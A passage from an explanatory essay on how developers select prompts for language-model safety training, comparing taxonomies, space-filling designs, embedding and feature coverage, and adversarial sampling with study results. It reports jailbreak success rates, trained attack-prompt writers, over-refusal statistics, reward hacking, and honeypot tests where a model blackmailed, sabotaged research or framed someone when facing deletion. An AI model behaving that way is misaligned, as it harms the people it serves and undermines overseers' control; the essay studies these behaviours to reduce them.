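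The second stage had a clearer effect. Maiya and colleagues had the original Llama model answer a question, then had the trained model continue the conversation. A classifier identified the intended persona with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.95 after both stages of training, and 0.79 after only the first. The models' ability to stay in character therefore depends a good deal on data that didn't come from the list of prompts.

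### What the authors didn't think of

A taxonomy can look thorough and still leave out a whole kind of situation. Kutasov and colleagues describe the ordinary harmlessness environments in their experiments as diverse in topic, but most consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt with a brief system prompt or none. These environments lacked tools, and adding more topics would not have supplied them. An omission near the top of a taxonomy is especially damaging because it removes every prompt that would have come below it.

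Each added dimension multiplies the number of requests needed to cover every combination. TRIDENT's 14 intents and six families of jailbreak make 84 combinations, so a set of 3,000 requests would average about 36 for each. Adding ten languages and a division between chats and tool use would make 1,680 combinations, with fewer than two requests for each on average. Developers can avoid filling every combination by choosing a value at random along each dimension, as Wu and colleagues do with tactics. This keeps each dimension varied but may miss a dangerous combination.

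The problem is worse when a model writes the taxonomy. If a model doesn't recognise that a kind of situation requires care, it will probably handle that situation badly and also fail to list it. The missing strata would then be the ones where training is most needed. Fang and colleagues have each model write the requests it will train on. In Anthropic's main experiments with advice prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the prompts and trained on them. The researchers chose it over Claude Opus 4 to write the prompts because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. That choice may have improved the data, but it could not remove Sonnet 4's own blind spots.

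Open-ended layers are a partial remedy. Wu and colleagues invented related people so that the requests would go beyond the original 14 categories. When they sorted the requests again under two other taxonomies, their dataset was still the most even. But all of the requests were attempts to get harmful content from a chatbot. Open-ended layers add variety within the kind of situation the top of the taxonomy describes, but are less likely to produce a different kind.

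Developers can also revise the taxonomy after seeing failures. Anthropic did so after the blackmail tests, when it added tool definitions to its harmlessness environments. Kutasov and colleagues describe their standard process as forming a hypothesis about the cause, testing it, and trying remedies against an evaluation unlike the training data. One failure can reveal a whole missing stratum, so the correction may apply to many cases besides the original. Someone still has to find the failure first, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a finite set of scenarios.

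## The case for spreading prompts evenly through a measured space

A taxonomy with several dimensions soon has more combinations than a developer can write prompts for. Engineers who run slow computer simulations have a similar problem, because they can do only a few runs and don't know in advance which settings will give surprising results. They usually use a space-filling design, which spreads the runs as evenly as possible over the range of settings. In *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, Lin and Tang (2014) recommend this when the experimenter knows little about how the output depends on the inputs.

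For prompts, the unknown output is the failure rate f(x). If similar prompts have similar failure rates, a training set that contains a similar prompt for every possible prompt gives some protection whatever the target distribution is.

### Two meanings of even

A maximin design maximizes the smallest distance between any two chosen points, which avoids near-duplicates. A minimax design minimizes the largest distance from any point in the space to the nearest chosen point, which avoids gaps.

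Maximin and minimax designs can differ. On a line from 0 to 1, the maximin design with three points is 0, 1/2 and 1. Neighbouring points are 1/2 apart, but some places on the line are 1/4 from the nearest design point. The minimax design is 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, and no place on the line is more than 1/6 from the nearest design point. Lin and Tang point out that maximin designs tend to put points on or near the boundary. For prompts, the boundary consists of the most extreme cases.

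Minimax designs have a clearer theoretical justification. Write h for the fill distance, which is the largest distance from any point in the space to the nearest chosen point. Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, review a theorem about estimating a smooth function from its values at the chosen points. The worst error anywhere is at most

C · hˢ · ‖f‖,

where C doesn't depend on the points, ‖f‖ measures how irregular the function is, and s depends on the smoothness that the estimation method assumes. Reducing h therefore lowers the limit on the error everywhere. For language models this is only an analogy. Adding one tool definition to a prompt may change a model's behaviour abruptly, and the theorem doesn't allow for jumps.

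Finding the best minimax subset of a large pool of prompts takes too much computation, but greedy k-center selection approximates it. It starts with a random prompt, then repeatedly adds the prompt that is farthest from its nearest already chosen prompt. *Cold PAWS* (2023), a paper on learning from partly labelled data, proves that the result is within a factor of two of the optimum under both definitions. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used the method to choose images for people to label.

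### Seven prompts from 16,807 combinations

K-center selection needs a pool of existing prompts. A Latin hypercube works the other way round, by choosing the attributes first and leaving a person or model to write prompts that fit. Suppose a developer describes prompts by five attributes and divides each into seven levels. There are 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. A Latin hypercube of seven prompts uses every level of every attribute exactly once, as in this example:

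| Prompt | Topic | Language | Tool access | Pressure from user | Conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| F | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| G | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Seven prompts can cover every level of each attribute, but few combinations of levels. The ten pairs of attributes allow 490 pairs of levels, and this design includes 70. A badly chosen Latin hypercube can also lie on a diagonal, with level 1 of every attribute in the first prompt, level 2 in the second, and so on. Heavy pressure would then occur only in long conversations with extensive tool access, and the model might learn to resist it only there.

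An orthogonal array of 49 prompts solves this by including every pair of levels from different attributes exactly once. The developer can build one by numbering each attribute's levels from 0 to 6 and letting the first two attributes, a and b, take all 49 combinations. The other three attributes are then a + b, a + 2b and a + 3b, each replaced by its remainder after division by 7. Drawing 49 combinations at random would cover about 64% of the pairs on average, and reaching 99% would take about 220 combinations. The array contains only one in seven of the possible triples, so it may miss a failure that requires a particular combination of topic, language and tool.

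These designs work for a handful of attributes. Lin and Tang describe filling a high-dimensional space with a limited number of points as "a very ambitious, if not hopeless, undertaking", because the number of points needed grows so quickly with the number of dimensions. They suggest spreading the points evenly over a few dimensions at a time, as the array does. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) adds that in high dimensions the design points may lie far from anything observed. An embedding often has more than a thousand dimensions, and most points in the space correspond to no text that anyone would write, so developers who measure distance with embeddings usually generate a large pool of prompts first and select from it.

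### Spreading simulated users

In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) apply the attribute approach to simulated people. They contrast density matching, which reproduces the proportions of a real population, with support coverage, which includes the full range of traits and opinions. They prefer support coverage for stress tests, where a few unusual users may cause the worst failures.

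The generator takes a short description, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and two or three axes along which people differ. A language model first decides where each persona falls on the axes, then writes the details. One of the three starting programs picked the positions by quasi-random sampling, which spaces points more evenly than random sampling does. Another model then rewrote the programs over 500 rounds, keeping those whose personas gave the most varied answers to questionnaires.

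On ten new questionnaires, the best program covered 82% of the space of possible answers. Nemotron Personas, a collection based on US demographic statistics, covered 73%, and a generator that Claude Opus 4.6 had redesigned for diversity covered 65%.

Spreading personas this widely produced few implausible people. Three judge models rated between 93.0% and 99.2% of 1,000 personas as realistic. Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas' answers to a personality test with those of 1,000 real people. Almost all the personas (98%) fell within the human range, and together they spanned 62.9% of it, compared with 51.5% for Nemotron. They also came closer to the real proportions, although the program had aimed only for spread. This happened because the other personas clustered around agreeable, stereotyped answers, so spreading personas out also made them more realistic.

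Defenders of even spread can therefore argue that a developer who has covered the whole range can later resample it to match any target distribution, which isn't possible if the original sample matched today's users and left some people out. However, no one in this study trained an assistant on conversations with the personas, so the evidence is about the variety of simulated users and bears only indirectly on how a model trained on those conversations would behave.

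### Scoring diversity with embeddings

In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested whether more diverse training sets produce better models. They built 53 datasets of 10,000 examples each, using k-center selection, clustering, random sampling and other methods, and made some deliberately repetitive. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each dataset and combined each model's scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

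Measures based on vocabulary were useless, with correlations of about −0.3 with performance. The sum of all distances between embeddings did better, at 0.76, but it depends mostly on pairs that are already far apart. Yang and colleagues proposed a score called NovelSum:

NovelSum = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/rᵢⱼ) · √σⱼ · dᵢⱼ, with j ≠ i.

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between examples i and j, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if j is the nearest neighbour of i, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Close neighbours therefore count most. The density σⱼ is high when the original pool has many examples close to j. It increases distances in crowded areas such as mathematics and code, where a model may still learn different things from similar-looking examples.

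NovelSum's correlation with performance was 0.97 for Llama and 0.90 for a Qwen model trained on 25 datasets. Part of this comes from easy cases, since the 53 datasets included ones with only 100 distinct examples and ones from weaker sources. Among methods that selected from the same pool, the differences were smaller:

| Selection method, Llama 3 8B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.18 | 75.47 |
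| Greedy k-center | 6.33 | 75.30 |
| Clustering (k-means) | 6.33 | 75.46 |
| Greedy NovelSum | 6.47 | 78.07 |

K-center selection, which uses only distance, barely improved on random sampling here, although it was the best existing method on Qwen. The density term makes NovelSum a compromise between spreading prompts evenly and matching the pool. The correlation is sensitive to this balance. For Llama, it fell to 0.91 without the term and to 0.76 with σⱼ in place of its square root. Neither benchmark measures safety.

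### When the farthest point is a bad example

Greedy k-center selection picks the example least like those it already has, which is often a defective one. In *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the first images selected included overexposed photographs, cars half hidden by bushes and animals too small to make out. When the researchers corrupted some of the images, the method chose the noisy and blurry ones. Classifiers trained on small sets chosen this way did very badly.

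The equivalent in text might be a garbled message or an incoherent scenario. Sener and Savarese let their algorithm leave a fixed number of outliers uncovered. Yang and colleagues removed examples shorter than 256 tokens (words or parts of words) because they found that these were often poor in quality and far from everything else. That may suit general instruction data, but many real requests are short, so this kind of rule could remove some of the prompts a developer most wants.

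Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, argue that embedding distance also mixes differences in meaning with differences in response format and noise. They compress each embedding to 32 numbers and group examples by these, then select within each group for variety in finer features and for quality as judged by another model. A model trained on a random 10% of a set of image-and-text instructions reached 95.3% of the performance of one trained on the full set. Selecting the 10% by grouping alone raised this to 97.7%, and the full method raised it to 102.1%.

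### Counting features inside a model

The finer features come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activations. While processing a prompt, the model represents it as vectors of several thousand numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. The autoencoder learns a much larger dictionary of features and reconstructs each vector from only a few of them. In the simplest version, it computes z = ReLU(xW) from a vector x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and reconstructs x as zWᵀ. Training minimises

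‖x − zWᵀ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Many of the resulting features respond to a recognisable subject, such as biological weapons or copyright law. A developer can then define coverage without using distances, as the share of relevant features that at least one training prompt activates.

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between this kind of coverage and performance. The researchers looked for features that were active in a large reference corpus but absent from a training set, and had a model write examples to activate them. A model trained on 2,000 such examples did about as well on a chat benchmark as one trained on 300,000 from Magpie.

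*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a report from the developers of the Qwen models, applies the method to safety. A judge model read descriptions of the features and picked out those relevant to safety. For each of these target features, a model wrote a direct request and disguised versions of it, and the researchers kept only the prompts that activated the feature. The resulting prompts covered 99.74% of the target features, while the same number of randomly generated safety prompts left substantial gaps. Sampling from an existing dataset also increased coverage slowly. The high figure is unsurprising, because the researchers selected the prompts using the same measure they later reported.

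The results after fine-tuning are a better test. The Qwen researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on general instructions plus 8,000 safety examples, and varied the source of the safety examples.

| Safety examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
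| 4,000 existing, 4,000 feature-driven | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

Accuracy here is 100% minus the average of the two error rates. Feature-driven prompts, which covered nearly every safety feature, raised it by nearly six points over random synthetic ones. All of the gain came from reducing over-refusal, while slightly more attacks succeeded. The report describes coverage as a proxy that doesn't guarantee better behaviour.

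### Five ways to choose 1,200 safety prompts

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared five rules for selecting prompts. They used each rule to choose 1,200 prompts from the main TRIDENT dataset, then fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model on each set. The model could follow instructions but had no safety training. To find safety features, they looked for features that were active more often in safety data than in ordinary instructions.

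The table gives the share of unsafe answers, averaged separately over two tests with plain harmful requests, two with jailbreaks, and all six tests in the study.

| Selection rule | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | All six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.8% | 22.0% | 13.1% |
| Embedding clusters | 5.1% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| Fewest safety features | 4.5% | 24.1% | 13.2% |
| Most safety features | 6.8% | 14.3% | 10.9% |
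| Most safety features per word | 4.3% | 13.7% | 8.9% |

Selecting for features clearly helped against jailbreaks and worked better than clustering by embeddings. But the rule designed to cover the fewest features was about as good as random sampling overall, and better on plain requests. If coverage were the main cause of safe behaviour, that rule should have done much worse.

The simple feature count did poorly on plain requests because it favors long prompts. Long prompts activate more features, so a greedy rule fills the set with them, and many are jailbreaks. Li, Yu and colleagues corrected for length by dividing the number of newly covered features by the number of words. In one ranking of 18,773 prompts, a 17-word question about escaping justice for corporate fraud came eighth, and a 212-word request that repeatedly returned to the justification of violent protests came last.

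Dividing by length introduces its own bias. A prompt for an agent may contain a long system prompt, several tool definitions and many earlier turns, but only one sentence that matters for safety. The rule would rank such a prompt very low, so the selected set might contain few agent prompts. Counting only the words in the user's latest message might help, but the study didn't test this.

A model has to learn which requests are harmless as well as which are harmful, so even good coverage of harmful requests is not enough. When Li, Yu and colleagues trained a model on 2,400 safety prompts alone, it refused 56% of the harmless requests in five tests of over-refusal. Replacing half of the prompts with harmless ones that looked dangerous reduced this to 28%, but the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 4.4%. A space built only from features of harmful text doesn't show the boundary between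 harmful and harmless requests.

### Spread matters most when the budget is small

*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) spreads out preference pairs instead of prompts. Each pair is a prompt with a better and a worse response, and direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. *DOG-DPO* represents each pair by the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two responses, which indicates roughly how training on the pair would change the model.

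One method selected 30,000 of the 259,000 pairs in five safety datasets (11.6%), using a log-determinant criterion borrowed from D-optimal design. The criterion measures the volume spanned by the selected vectors, so a pair whose vector points the same way as an earlier one adds almost nothing. The method also gives more weight to strong differences and, to guard against outliers, less weight to unusual ones.

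The robustness scores below are 100% minus the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 74.6% before this training.

| Selection | 10,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.0% | 81.1% |
| Embedding clusters | 90.7% | 89.8% |
| DOG-DPO without the diversity term | 90.8% | 96.1% |
| DOG-DPO | 95.6% | 96.6% |

Training on all 259,000 pairs gave 97.7%, so a ninth of the data gave most of the benefit. Full training had a larger lead on tests of truthfulness and toxicity, at 60.3% against 57.6%. The diversity term added almost five points with 10,000 pairs but only half a point with 30,000, and the pattern was the same for the smaller Gemma model. A larger selection will include most directions anyway, which would explain the smaller gain. Careful spacing may therefore matter less for synthetic data, where another prompt costs little, than when training or checking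 responses is expensive. This is only indirect evidence about spacing prompts, though, because two pairs with the same prompt can point in different directions if their responses differ.

### Who chooses the space

An even design gives rare and common regions equal weight, which can weaken the density-ratio bound for matched prompts. If a developer spreads prompts evenly over 1,000 regions and one of them accounts for 10% of real use, that region gets 0.1% of the training set, so the ratio C is at least 100. Adding a sample of ordinary traffic would quickly reduce C, so this is more a reason to combine the two designs than to abandon even spread.

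The choice of what to measure is harder to correct. Li, Yu and colleagues tried replacing their statistical test for safety features with the judgement of a language model, which marked 11,470 features as relevant. The resulting Llama model was about as safe, but it refused 39% of harmless requests instead of 28%. Both sets of prompts covered their intended features, and the difference came from the choice of features.

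Selection also can't add kinds of prompts that the pool lacks. An even sample of TRIDENT contains no prompts about agents with access to email, however finely the autoencoder divides the space. An orthogonal array would include them if tool access were one of its attributes, but a developer can overlook that attribute as easily as a stratum.

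## The case for prompts the model gets wrong

Adversarial sampling selects prompts based on the current model's failures, rather than a list of situations or the distances between prompts. It can therefore reveal an overlooked attribute, such as tool access, that causes failures, if some candidate prompts include it.

The earlier hypothetical model fails on 0.1% of chat prompts (99% of use) and 20% of tool-using prompts (1% of use). A thousand prompts drawn from real use would produce about three failures, and the other 997 responses would leave nothing to correct. Suppose the developer instead draws prompts in proportion to their contribution to the expected failure rate R:

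q(x) = p(x) · f(x) / R.

Tool-using prompts then make up 67% of the training set. If training cuts their failure rate to 1%, the same formula gives them only 9% of the next set. Developers therefore have to choose the prompts again as the model changes, and failures collected from a year-old model may be of little use for training the current one.

Reinforcement learning typically compares several responses to a prompt and makes the better ones more likely, so the model learns nothing from a prompt on which it always succeeds or always fails. The most useful prompts are those the model sometimes gets wrong. If it always gets a prompt wrong, someone has to supply a good response.

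*DT-Guard* (2026), which trains a safety classifier, reports separate results for cases the classifier persistently got wrong and cases it got right only some of the time. Supplying correct answers for the persistent failures raised its F1 score from 0.860 to 0.864, and preference training on the other cases then raised it to 0.878. The two stages used different training methods, so the choice of cases may not explain the whole difference between the gains.

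### Scoring prompts by the model's own responses

The simplest way to find failures is to take an existing pool of prompts and estimate f for each. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) did this in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* for two Llama models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset, and had each model answer every request 64 times. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the prompt's score was the share of harmful answers.

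Gupta and colleagues dropped the prompts that never drew a harmful answer, about half of the total, and the handful that always did. They paired each remaining prompt with one of the model's own safe answers, sorted the pairs by score, and fine-tuned the model on the hardest half. Most of the prompts in the easier half had drawn three or fewer harmful answers out of 64. The procedure needs no human-written answers, but it takes a lot of computation. For the larger model, 320,000 sampled answers yielded 1,194 training prompts.

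The table shows how often attacks from WildJailbreak's test set succeeded, and how often the models refused harmless requests that only look like attacks.

| Training prompts | Attacks, 8B | Look-alikes refused, 8B | Attacks, 3B | Look-alikes refused, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 1.1% | 90.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 91.4% |
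| Hardest half, plus look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 3.4% | 66.2% |
| Random half, plus look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 52.4% |

Training on harmful prompts alone cut the attack success rate to 1–3%, but it also made the models refuse many harmless requests. On two tests of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. Refusals of plainly harmless prompts rose from about 5% to 32–55%. Fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts had a much smaller effect, so the harmful prompts were responsible.

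Gupta and colleagues then added one harmless look-alike for every harmful prompt, paired with a helpful answer from the same model. This cut refusals of look-alikes to 30–51% on the larger model and 52–72% on the smaller one. The success rate of attacks rose by two to six percentage points.

The random half is a useful baseline, but it came from the same pool of prompts that the model sometimes failed, so the comparison is between harder and easier failures. It shows little about how failures compare with ordinarily sampled prompts. Without look-alikes, the choice hardly mattered. With them, models trained on the hardest half let through about three fewer attacks per hundred than models trained on the random half, but the larger model also refused 19 more look-alikes per hundred and the smaller one 14 more. If attacks and look-alikes are equally common, the harder prompts are worth using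 only if a harmful answer is at least about seven times as bad as a needless refusal for the larger model, or about four times as bad for the smaller one.

### Why refusal spreads to harmless requests

A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless language. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a video of fake customer testimonials. If every such request in training ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse in response to "can you help me" or "create a video".

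To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep everything else. A Llama model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After fine-tuning on the harmful originals, it refused all the harmless versions. It also refused 96% of looser paraphrases that left out several original details.

The usual remedy is to mix in ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 of these with 248 harmless prompts derived from the harmful training requests. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with the ordinary instructions, but only 1% when trained with the matched prompts. On a test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refusals fell from nearly 100% to 59%. They counted refusals crudely, by searching for stock phrases, but the gap on mathematics is far too large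 to be explained by measurement errors.

But the matched prompts did worse on one test of harmful requests, where attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.4% with the ordinary instructions. Both rates are far below the 86% before training.

Over-refusal is thus partly a result of which prompts the developer chose. A defender of adversarial sampling can reply that a needless refusal is also a failure, so the search should look for it too. Li, Yu and colleagues did this when they made the harmless half of their 2,400 prompts. A model rewrote a harmless request to look more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged it, and the same model, in a separate role, checked that it was still harmless. An experienced annotator approved 91% of a sample of 200.

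Llama trained on their mixture refused about as many harmless requests as it did after training on all 262,000 examples in WildJailbreak (28% against 29%), but gave unsafe answers less than half as often (4.4% against 10.8%). WildJailbreak also contains harmless look-alikes, so including them isn't enough to explain the result. After training on 2,400 harmless prompts alone, the model refused only 18% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 27% of harmful ones.

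### Writing new prompts against the model

Scoring can only select from prompts that already exist. A developer can also have a model write new ones aimed at the current model's weaknesses. Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, set this up as a game between a creator, which writes prompts, and a solver, which answers them. Their method, eva, favours prompts with high regret. The regret on prompt x is

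regret(x) = b(x) − r(x),

where r(x) is the average reward of the solver's responses and b(x) is the average that the best possible model would receive. A low reward alone is a poor guide, because an incoherent prompt gets low rewards from every model. Its regret is close to zero, since no amount of training would help.

Because b(x) is unknown, eva estimates it by sampling several responses and taking the gap between the highest and lowest reward. It then picks prompts with probability proportional to this gap and has a language model rewrite them into harder and more varied versions. The solver answers the new prompts and is trained to prefer its best response to its worst. Both the gaps and the prompts change in the next round.

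If a model misbehaves every time in some situation, the estimate would make it look as if the model had nothing to learn there. When three responses to a prompt score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the gap is 0.7. When all three score 0.2, the gap is zero, even if a better model would score 0.9.

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. After ordinary preference training on 10,000 prompts, the model won 51.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. They then trained it for another round on rewritten prompts, varying how eva chose which prompts to rewrite.

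| Prompts favoured for rewriting | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Large gap between best and worst response | 60.1% |
| No preference | 57.5% |
| Lowest average reward | 56.7% |
| Highest variance in reward | 54.8% |
| Small gap between best and worst response | 52.3% |

Favouring the prompts with the lowest rewards was no better than choosing at random, which fits the argument for regret. The ranking is uncertain, though, because the standard error of each win rate is about two percentage points with 500 requests. Variance and the gap also gave results more than five points apart, even though they measure almost the same thing. The clearest finding is that prompts with small gaps are a poor choice.

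Rewriting the selected prompts also helped, since training on them unchanged gave 55.3%. A fresh set of mostly human-written prompts gave 59.8%, nearly as good as eva. These figures measure general helpfulness, so they don't show whether regret is a good guide to safety training.

### Searches that settle on one tactic

A prompt writer that is rewarded for every failure has little incentive to try new kinds of prompts once it has found one that works. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a prompt writer against a fixed model and sorted its output into 35 known tactics. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the prompts, even though the writer had started from varied requests.

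Their remedy was to train both sides together. One model alternates between rewriting requests and answering them, and a judge model scores the result. Once the model has learned to resist a tactic, using it no longer earns a reward, so the model has to find a different tactic when it rewrites requests. With this method, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6. That is still a small fraction of the 35 tactics, so a developer may also want to set quotas by tactic.

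Half of the starting requests were harmless, and the writer also scored a point whenever the answering side refused one of them. On Qwen2.5 14B, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 74% of the time before training, 51% after training on fixed prompts, and 37% after training against a writer that kept changing. In all three cases, the model complied with about 96% of harmless requests on a separate test.

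Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that if neither side can improve, the model responds safely to every prompt. Refusing always earns at least a neutral score, so a model that gave a harmful answer to any prompt could do better by refusing. But a model that refuses everything would also satisfy the guarantee, and "safe" means only that the judge model rates the response as safe. The remaining 37% shows how far practical training can stop from the point where neither side can improve.

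*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses two separate models instead, which leaves the developer with a trained prompt writer that may be useful in later tests. But anyone who obtained the prompt writer could use it to attack other models.

### Likely failures instead of worst cases

A model can learn to avoid the specific failures that a search has found and still fail in similar ways. Gupta and colleagues' results show some sign of this. Their training prompts came from WildJailbreak, and the largest improvements were on WildJailbreak's own test. On WildGuardMix, another set of disguised requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 3.2% to 2.9% with the hardest half plus look-alikes, and rose to 4.4% with the random half plus look-alikes.

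Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace such narrow patches to the usual method of adversarial training, which takes a fixed set of harmful requests and searches for the worst small change to each. The resulting models resist elaborate attacks but can fail on ordinary prompts that the set left out, such as the same request in the past tense or another language.

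Their method, distributional adversarial training, samples prompts that are likely to lead to harmful responses. They define a prompt's probability as proportional to how common it is in natural language multiplied by how often a harmful response follows it. This is the p(x) · f(x) rule with general language in place of the developer's own traffic. They sampled prompts by having a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, reconstruct prompts that might have preceded a given harmful response. They generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they were training. They then trained the model with small worst-case changes added to its internal representation of each prompt.

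A behaviour counted as broken if any of five attacks succeeded. After this training, 36% of behaviours were broken on Llama 3 8B, compared with 77% for the next best defence and 100% for the original model. Most of that lead comes from one attack, which generates prompts the same way the training data was generated. Older methods did about as well against the other four. The result shows that training on likely failures protects against more failures of that type, but it does not establish how much the training helps against unrelated ones.

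An ablation gives better evidence for adversarial sampling. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, chosen from the same 1,000 candidates. When both models were equally willing to answer harmless requests, the first resisted 78% of these attacks and the second 39%. Training on just one effective prompt per behaviour raised resistance to 46%, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. The number of effective prompts also mattered, since going from one to 16 raised resistance from 46% to 78%.

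Over-refusal remained a problem. In one test, the original Llama complied with 66% of the harmless prompts and the trained model with 46%. Several older defences scored similarly to the trained model, so the new method gave more protection with roughly the same increase in over-refusal.

### When the score is wrong

Everything so far assumes that a response's score reflects its quality. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found a large set of prompts for which this was false. They added five million new prompts to the original one million and saw no improvement. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the trained model's responses above reference answers that should have been hard to beat. The researchers read the responses and found that many were worse than the references. The model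 had learned phrasings that raised its score without improving the answer, which is known as reward hacking.

The Pre-PPO selection method keeps only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores in each subject area, on the assumption that the model has not yet learned to exploit the reward model on those prompts. Adding them to the original prompts raised a large model's overall score on a broad set of tests from 34.0 to 35.1. In experiments with a smaller model, keeping 10% worked better than keeping 20% or 50%. The tests covered subjects such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, so the results support using hard prompts in general training more than in safety training.

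Pre-PPO also shows a weakness in adversarial sampling. A search for low scores would miss the hacked responses, which were failures that had received high scores. Pre-PPO avoids making the hacking worse, but correcting it requires a better reward model.

The opposite error, a good response with a low score, may be more damaging because selecting low-scoring prompts concentrates it. Suppose a safety classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers. With 64 answers per prompt, it would flag at least one answer for 47% of the prompts the model handles perfectly. If three classifiers vote and their errors are independent, that falls to about 2%. Gupta and colleagues' cutoff also helps, since on the larger model a prompt needed about six harmful answers to reach the hardest half. But voting doesn't help when all the classifiers make the same mistake, as they might with a violent scene for a crime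 novel. Such a prompt could rank among the hardest, and the model would learn to refuse it.

Some hard examples are harmful to train on even when their labels are correct. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) ranked preference pairs by how badly a model trained on other pairs predicted which response was better. Including the hardest pairs lowered the win rate on a chat benchmark by 9.4%. Reversing the labels on the hardest 40% did not help, so Gao and colleagues concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. This test is fairly weak, because if a third of those pairs were mislabelled, reversing all of them would leave two thirds wrong.

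Their preferred explanation is that the hardest pairs were beyond the model's ability. Results from larger models support this. The best share of the data to use, counting from the easiest pairs, rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses almost the same measure of difficulty but proposes keeping the difficult pairs. The disagreement may matter less for clearly harmful requests, where the better response is usually obvious, than for pairs of chat answers that differ only slightly. For those pairs, a developer would have to find the useful level of difficulty by experiment and repeat the experiment for each new model.

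## The case for teaching principles on prompts unlike the target situations

Supporters of the fifth view accept that nobody can list every situation in which a model might misbehave. They choose prompts that bring out reasons for good conduct, such as why an agent shouldn't deceive its overseers, even if the prompts look nothing like the cases the developer fears.

The argument for this view rests on how training on one prompt changes f on others, not on the density-ratio bound. If a kind of prompt never appears in training, q(x) is zero, C is infinite and the bound allows any failure rate. Suppose a model learns from examples in which an assistant declines to blackmail an engineer. It could learn that coercion is wrong, or only that it should ignore emails about affairs. Both lessons fit the examples but lead to different conduct elsewhere. Explaining the refusal in the response makes the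 narrow lesson less likely, and so does using varied prompts that have little in common except the reason for refusing.

### Honeypots against advice

The main evidence comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who measured Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypot tests, which are scenarios that give a model the chance to misbehave. In the blackmail test, the model handles a company's email and has a goal, such as serving American interests. It learns that an employee is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. In the other two tests, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

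The researchers first tried training on scenarios similar to the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could advance it by unethical means. In one, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats is about to compete with a rival system for all the repair work in the region, and emails from staff suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation, but this lowered the misalignment rate only to 15%.

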